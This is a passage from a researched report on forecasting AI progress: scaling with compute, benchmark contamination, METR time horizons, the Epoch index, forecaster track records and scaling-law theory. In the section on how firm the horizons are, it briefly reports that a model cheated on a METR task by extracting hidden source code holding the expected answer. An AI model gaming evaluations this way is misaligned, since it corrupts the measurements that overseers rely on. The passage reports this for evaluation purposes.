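Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. It points out that small recent models often beat much larger old ones, for example that Llama 3 8B outperforms BLOOM and Falcon 180B. It attributes much of the progress to methods that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning and having models write out their reasoning. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, Hooker had already asked whether bigger is always better.

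The data that Ruan and colleagues collected allow a check on the pretrained versions of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute in FLOPs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 69.6% |

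BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about half as much compute. Llama 3 8B also scored close to Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size but used similar compute. These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to scores, but not that compute is. Falcon 180B is better evidence for Hooker's argument. It used five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B but scored only slightly higher on MMLU, and it did no better than Llama 2 70B.

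A model's size no longer closely tracks its training compute, partly because developers want models that are cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers train smaller models on more text and use distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one. Distillation makes compute harder to count, because the small model's total may leave out the compute that went into the larger one. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a similar omission explains why Microsoft's Phi models score unusually high for their compute. The published total leaves out the compute used to generate their training text.

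Zhang and colleagues tested Hooker's argument more directly by fitting a boundary that depends on model size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. A forecast for maths based on the early models would therefore have been badly wrong, as Hooker's argument implies. But the estimated effect of size on the boundary was larger at the end than at the start on both benchmarks.

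In the plot of maths scores against compute, the newly tested models raised the boundary mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of a general improvement at low compute. This fits with the success of small models, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough text.

Hooker's conclusion also depends on the choice of tests. The essay used an older version of the leaderboard, on which Zhang and colleagues found that extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. They suggest that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Among leading models, many of them closed, scores on one newer test, GPQA, rose with compute, but scores on two others, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, showed no such pattern. Compute therefore predicts the attainable score on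 knowledge tests reasonably well, at least for a year or so. For maths, a forecaster also has to predict how quickly training methods will improve.

### Practice on test-like questions

Newer models may also score higher because they have had more practice at the kind of task being tested. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training text. They don't consider this cheating, and it doesn't require the test's own questions, but it changes what a score measures. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test. If it has learned to answer with a letter, it will score about 70%, because it will guess about a quarter of the rest correctly. If it hasn't, it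 may score only 25%, about what random guessing would get.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 pretrained models and found that, at equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point after every model was fine-tuned on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. By one measure, this reduced the apparent progress in scores for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of what it had been.

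Memorised test questions probably don't explain the original gap on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored models by the probabilities they assigned to the text of each answer. But when the researchers rewrote the same questions so that models had to pick a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

Fine-tuning also made the scores much more predictable. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores beforehand and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The compute at which scores began to rise above guessing fell from 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to 5.6 × 10²⁰, although the pretraining had not changed.

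For MMLU, the smoother trend is probably also more accurate, because the practice mainly teaches the answer format. This is less certain for GSM8K, because 600,000 maths examples can teach a model some maths. In that case, the trend predicts how well models do after practising one kind of problem, which may be much more regular than their ability on problems they haven't practised. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that a model's scores on reasoning tests can vary substantially with the practice material, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set.

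Observational scaling laws may have the same problem. If developers all prepare their models for the same popular benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks will rise together and predict one another well, but scores on a new kind of test may not follow the pattern. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for test questions leaking into training data.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing scores on AIME 2025 with scores on MATH-500, an older set of maths problems. Models released after AIME 2025 might have trained on its questions, and should then do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the difference was not statistically significant. But this comparison could easily miss the effect of general practice at competition maths, which would raise both scores.

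## Extrapolating the best models' abilities over time

Many people want to know what the best model anywhere will be able to do by, say, the end of 2027. Forecasters usually plot the best models' results against their release dates and extend the line, because nobody knows how much compute that future model will get, what methods its developers will use or how much of the research AI will have done. A forecaster who knows a planned model's compute can instead estimate its attainable score from a compute-based boundary.

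That line may not stay straight. If investment stopped growing, compute would soon stop growing too. Progress in methods might also slow, because some methods help only at large scale. The line could instead bend upwards if better models speed up research on the next ones.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

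METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group gets this number. It hires people with about five years' experience on average, mostly to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

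Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58. On this curve, the model would complete 63% of two-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so flat that changing the success rate by 5 percentage points near 50% moves the horizon by about 40%.

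A horizon of five hours measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The table shows how far the horizon has risen. The first four figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last, based on a 40-hour working week, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update.

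| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 4.0 months |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon quadrupled in six months, which is one doubling every three months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time for the whole trend was seven months, and Faisal reports a current estimate of 3.6 months. In a year, a horizon of one working week would grow to 3.3 weeks at the earlier rate and about ten weeks at the current one.

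*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' compute. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

### How firm the horizons are

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. To set an upper limit, METR needs tasks that a model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

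METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, but its full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

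The shape of the fitted curve can also make a horizon estimate misleading. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model solved roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* attributes the low estimate to the model's failure on every task that took two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The post counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range.

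Some of the uncertainty comes from METR's choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is small next to the intervals. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was a bigger problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

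The long-run trend is more certain than any single measurement. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew about 600-fold in 42 months, doubling every 4.6 months. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would be 4.1 or 5.1 months. This doesn't show how long the trend will last. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It can't usefully fit an S-shaped curve because growth hasn't started to slow, so the data don't show where it would level off.

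### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach, combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. A score of 90% on an easy benchmark can't be compared directly with 90% on a hard one, but results from models tested on both show how much harder the second one is.

The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(M − B)))

where M is the model's place on the index, B is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when M equals B. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

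The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The effect on a single benchmark's score depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A 14-point gain on the index would raise a model's score from 20% to 43% on WeirdML and from 20% to 83% on ARC-AGI.

A forecast for a new benchmark can be badly wrong because the benchmark's slope is not yet known. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. On trend, the index rises about 16 points in fourteen months. Starting from 5%, that rise gives a score of 16% with WeirdML's slope and 62% with ARC-AGI's, so a forecaster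 who got the general trend right could still have been much too low. The only scores available in July 2025 were near zero, and such scores contain little information about the slope.

In November 2026, the index was above its trend. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A line that starts at GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year reaches 167.5 by November 2026, so the new record came more than five months early. GPT-6 Astra had also been about four points above the line, which is another sign of faster growth, but two releases are too few to establish a new rate.

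OpenAI's internal figures show a trend in the same direction. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that progress on the company's own version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

### How human forecasters have done

Forecasters can adjust an extrapolated trend for new methods or a shortage of chips, which in principle should make their forecasts more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP forecasting panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

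| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
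| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two questions, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, predicted the slowest progress, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

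OpenAI says it met one of its targets on time. In autumn 2025 it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced that month that it had one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

The worst miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

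The five misses in the table are closer to one bad call about the pace of progress than to five separate mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the new trend continued, so the forecasts were all too low.

Todd's other error was easier to avoid. On a curve like the index's, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that add the same number of points every year will therefore be far too low while scores are still small.

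Most of the forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much. They did underestimate benchmark scores and revenue, but that was over one unusual period, so it would be risky to correct every new forecast by the same amount, particularly as Todd's own forecasts became more accurate after late 2025.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

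The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. The group has since moved its dates later, and in August 2026 even its most bullish member gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

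The group changed its mind on 10 November, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic published five days earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Overall, it estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

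Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

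| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Earlier model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

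For the filtered model, the group simulates many futures under different assumptions, keeps those in which AI's speed-up matches the estimate for November 2026, and looks at when the superhuman researcher arrives in them. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the arrival dates moved later, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept.

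All the authors now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report justifies some revision, but the new dates are less secure than the agreement between methods suggests. Filtering keeps only futures to which the old model gave very low probability. If the model failed because its structure was wrong, futures that match one number may still mispredict the next year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and reached no strong conclusion. Several of the simpler methods also rely on data from the same company.

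The input is uncertain too. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end is no higher than what the group assumed for May. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% share.

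The acceleration is also hard to see without the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that AI's help with research will build on itself in this way. He estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote this before METR's report, and he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

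### Task lengths inside the companies

Naam (2026) later objects to the charts themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real work at those companies. Index scores can be converted into METR horizons because both rise with time. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

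OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own, for two ranges of human working time. If we place each range at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through the two points, we get these horizons:

| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
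|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. At 50% success, the gap is smaller but still large, since METR's working week is about 18 times 2.2 hours. Naam is right that nobody should read the METR chart as the length of task a company can hand to an AI.

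Naam also argues that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than those in the charts. In the table, this is true of the 80% horizon, which hardly changes in seven months. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in that time, doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but not dramatically so.

The main reply to Naam is that benchmarks don't measure what workplaces require. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR describes: the tasks don't involve working with other agents, few have tight resource limits, and few penalize mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable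 work.

Workplace tasks can also fail for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. Suppose that 15% of the tasks given to agents are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a file. An agent must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On OpenAI's October curve, that alone would make the 80% horizon about eight times shorter. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to the argument, and they are a good reason to compare horizons at 50% instead.

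Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could also lower the success rate if people give better agents harder work.

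Evidence from outside the AI companies also points to this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A forecast by date depends on whether the gap stays the same. A constant 18-fold gap is about four doublings, so at METR's current pace the workplace horizon would reach any given task length about 15 months after the benchmark horizon. If the workplace horizon instead keeps doubling every five months while METR's doubles every 3.6, the gap will grow to about 35-fold within a year and the delay will keep getting longer. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months and a changing mix of tasks, so they can't yet show which is happening.

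## Why theory yields few precise predictions

Nearly all the forecasts described so far extend a measured trend. For example, nobody calculated how steep Delphi's loss curve would be before Marin trained the small models. To do that, a theorist would have to derive the slope from the training text, the network's design and the training settings alone.

A fitted curve doesn't explain why a trend holds, so a forecaster can't tell how far the trend will continue and has to train a new ladder for every new recipe. With a derived formula, the forecaster could put in the new recipe and check whether the formula's assumptions still held. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them.

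### Networks simple enough to solve

Theorists can calculate the whole course of training for some very simple networks, such as deep linear networks. These multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that such a network learns each pattern in the data independently if its starting weights are suitable and its inputs are uncorrelated. A pattern here is a combination of inputs that tends to occur with a combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two are related.

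With two layers, the network represents one pattern by the product of two weights, u and v, and training reduces the loss ½(s − uv)². If the steps are very small, u changes at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and the learned strength a = uv follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is

a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the starting value. Learning is slow at first because its rate is proportional to a, then speeds up, and finally levels off as a approaches s. If a₀ is 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 at t = 1.04, but doesn't get halfway on a pattern of strength 1 until t = 3.45. At t = 2, it has learned practically all of the stronger pattern and 5% of the weaker one.

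So the theory gives the size and timing of each jump in advance. But a product of matrices is another matrix, so the network can only learn linear relationships. It can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but the formula doesn't predict when they will learn each one.

An ordinary nonlinear network becomes solvable if it is extremely wide. With the usual starting weights, each weight then hardly moves during training, although the many small movements together change the output a lot. The output is approximately

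f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the output before training, θ − θ₀ is the change in the weights, and g(x) shows how sensitive the output for input x is to each weight. Training on squared error then amounts to kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity is K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

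Theorists can also use the kernel to calculate the expected test error. The kernel splits the function the network should learn into components, each with a number λ that shows how easily the network learns it. With n noise-free examples and no regularisation, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of each component on average, where κ is set so that the fractions add up to n. Suppose there are 10 components with λ = 1 and 1,000 with λ = 0.001. With 20 examples, κ is about 0.091, so the network learns 92% of each easy component and 1% of each hard one. The expected test error follows from the fractions the network hasn't learned.

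Real networks learn new features, meaning useful internal descriptions of the data, while the features of the very wide network stay as they were at the start. The theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. It may suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in this sense. Wide networks do learn features if their weights are scaled differently. µP comes from that work, but it prescribes how settings should change with size and doesn't give the loss.

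Theorists have also solved some networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but each solution applies only to a special kind of data or task. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, rigorous work on scaling laws has progressed from linear regression to shallow networks that learn features. None of this work covers the Transformer or its attention mechanism.

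### Where the scaling exponent might come from

The exponent of a scaling law is a good test for a theory. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that this single number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that predicts it correctly has probably captured what matters about all three.

One explanation relies on the dimension of the data. Suppose that the inputs consist of many numbers but vary in only d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If it fits a linear approximation in each region, the error grows as the square of the width and the squared error as the fourth power. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d), and an exponent of 0.35 would mean that d is about 11. But d is hard to measure for text without first training a network on it.

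Another explanation is that language requires many skills, some much more often than others. In a simple model of this, the i-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1. A network of size m learns the m most common skills perfectly and none of the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which is approximately the integral of i^(−a) from m to infinity:

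m^(1−a)/(a − 1)

The exponent is therefore a − 1. Doubling the size cuts the loss by 22% if a is 1.35 but by only 7% if a is 1.1, so a forecaster would need to know a very precisely. Nobody has a list of the skills in language, so their frequencies can't be counted.

The same model gives an exponent for data. If the network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, D tokens are enough to learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/a), and the loss falls as D^(−(a−1)/a). With a = 1.35, the exponents are 0.35 for size and 0.26 for data. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are 0.35 and 0.37, so this version of the model can't explain both if m is proportional to the number of parameters.

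*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a third explanation. A language model represents tokens and concepts as directions in a space whose dimension is the model's width, m. There are far more than m tokens and concepts, so their directions have to overlap and interfere with one another. The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two typical directions is therefore about 1/m, and the loss from interference falls in proportion to 1/m.

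Liu and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct data made of many features. When the features stayed separate in the network, the exponent was close to a − 1, as in the skills model. When they overlapped strongly, it was close to 1 for several very different sets of feature frequencies, though it rose if a few features were much more common than the rest. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04 for four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This supports the theory, but the larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so some of the improvement may come from depth.

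*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the effects of width, vocabulary size and token frequencies together. Its predictions closely match results on two collections of real text. To make the calculation possible, the paper uses a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone and represents tokens by fixed random vectors, so the model doesn't have to learn features.

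### An exponent from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate an exponent for real text. Its theory uses two measurements. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text. Given n earlier tokens, the uncertainty above its floor is proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, the correlation is proportional to n^(−β).

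A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2), which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use earlier tokens only up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). This gives a horizon proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within the horizon, its reducible loss is the remaining uncertainty at that distance, which is proportional to

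P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues applied this to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained small Transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predicted ones within their margins of error, except for TinyStories when the fit included the last few points. In a stricter test, they measured the loss separately for predictions from different numbers of earlier tokens. The curves looked quite different, but rescaling them with γ and β made them nearly coincide, as the theory predicted.

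This is the strongest result of its kind, but it does not yet allow a forecast before any training. Counting every possible sequence of tokens is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Models of several designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also applies only when data, not model size or compute, limits the loss. It does not give the irreducible loss or the power law's coefficient, both of which are needed to predict a loss in nats.

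The predictions are also imprecise, because an error of 0.025 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 15% over a 333-fold increase in data. The experiments reached a horizon of only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent may change with more data.

### Exponents that don't depend on the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of today's language models are fixed, and that the data mainly affect the coefficients. Their formula for the loss is

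L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over the run, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The width term comes from overlapping features, and the depth term from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. The first term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the next token, its scores must grow further to reduce the loss, but the gradients that drive this growth shrink.

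The Chinchilla exponents follow from a short calculation. A model with width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. The best shape for a given size keeps m and ℓ in a fixed proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3), and the sum of the width and depth terms falls as N^(−1/3). If every step uses new text, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so the first term falls as D^(−1/3). The best split of compute C then increases N and D in the same proportion, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

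In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with the exponents free to vary and got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The first two agree with the theory. The third is about three standard errors below the predicted one third, a gap that Liu attributes to the rough link between τ and the number of tokens. For four Pythia models, where τ could be calculated directly, the exponent for training time was between 0.31 and 0.37.

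All these runs finished before the theory existed, and Liu chose the ones with the lowest losses because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which introduced the softmax argument, also limits the exponent of one third to an intermediate stage of training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside attention.

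Even if the theory is right, developers would still need a scaling ladder to measure the coefficients and the irreducible loss, which differ between model families. But they would have fewer constants to fit, so curves that fit the small runs equally well should differ less when extrapolated to larger ones.

Liu and Gore's data exponent is about twice the values that Cagnetta and colleagues derived. With ten times the text, the part of the loss that depends on data would fall by 54% under Liu and Gore's theory, compared with 28% or 35% under the other. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages of training. The statistics of the text would set the exponent early on, and the softmax would set it once the model makes confident predictions. An experiment that varied training steps and distinct text separately could help test this. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory,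 new text helps by revealing weaker correlations, while Liu and Gore expect extra steps to help even on reused text, provided it is good and varied enough.

Other evidence on whether exponents are fixed is mixed. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a study of forces between atoms in which the exponents depended on the architecture. In another study it lists, on machine translation, the data exponent stayed much the same across architectures but got worse when the training text included machine translations. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says an exponent can also depend on how researchers prepare the data and on whether the network learns features. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet predict exponents robustly in realistic settings, though they count Cagnetta's work as progress. They also say the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions,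 but Liu and Gore dispute this.

### Why there are so few derivations

The main reason is probably that we lack a theory of natural data. The equations of training are fully known, but every solvable model also needs some facts about the data, such as the strengths of its patterns or the frequencies of its skills. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works on such theories reports having yet to find a satisfying theory of data. Cagnetta's result suggests that a complete description of language may not be necessary, since two measured numbers were enough to predict one exponent.

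Interactions between training settings are a smaller obstacle. *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes that theorists still can't predict how exponents and coefficients change with the batch size, the learning-rate schedule or the order of the data. But µP handles some of these interactions, and a developer can avoid others by using the same fixed rules for every model in a ladder, as Marin does.

Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most quantities in deep learning follow no simple law, or appear not to until someone plots them against the right variable. For example, the loss curves of the eight Pythia models look different, but they nearly coincide when Liu and Gore plot them against τ and subtract the loss at which each would level off. So not seeing a law is only weak evidence that none exists. But researchers are more likely to publish results on quantities that follow a neat curve,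 which makes deep learning look more regular than it is.

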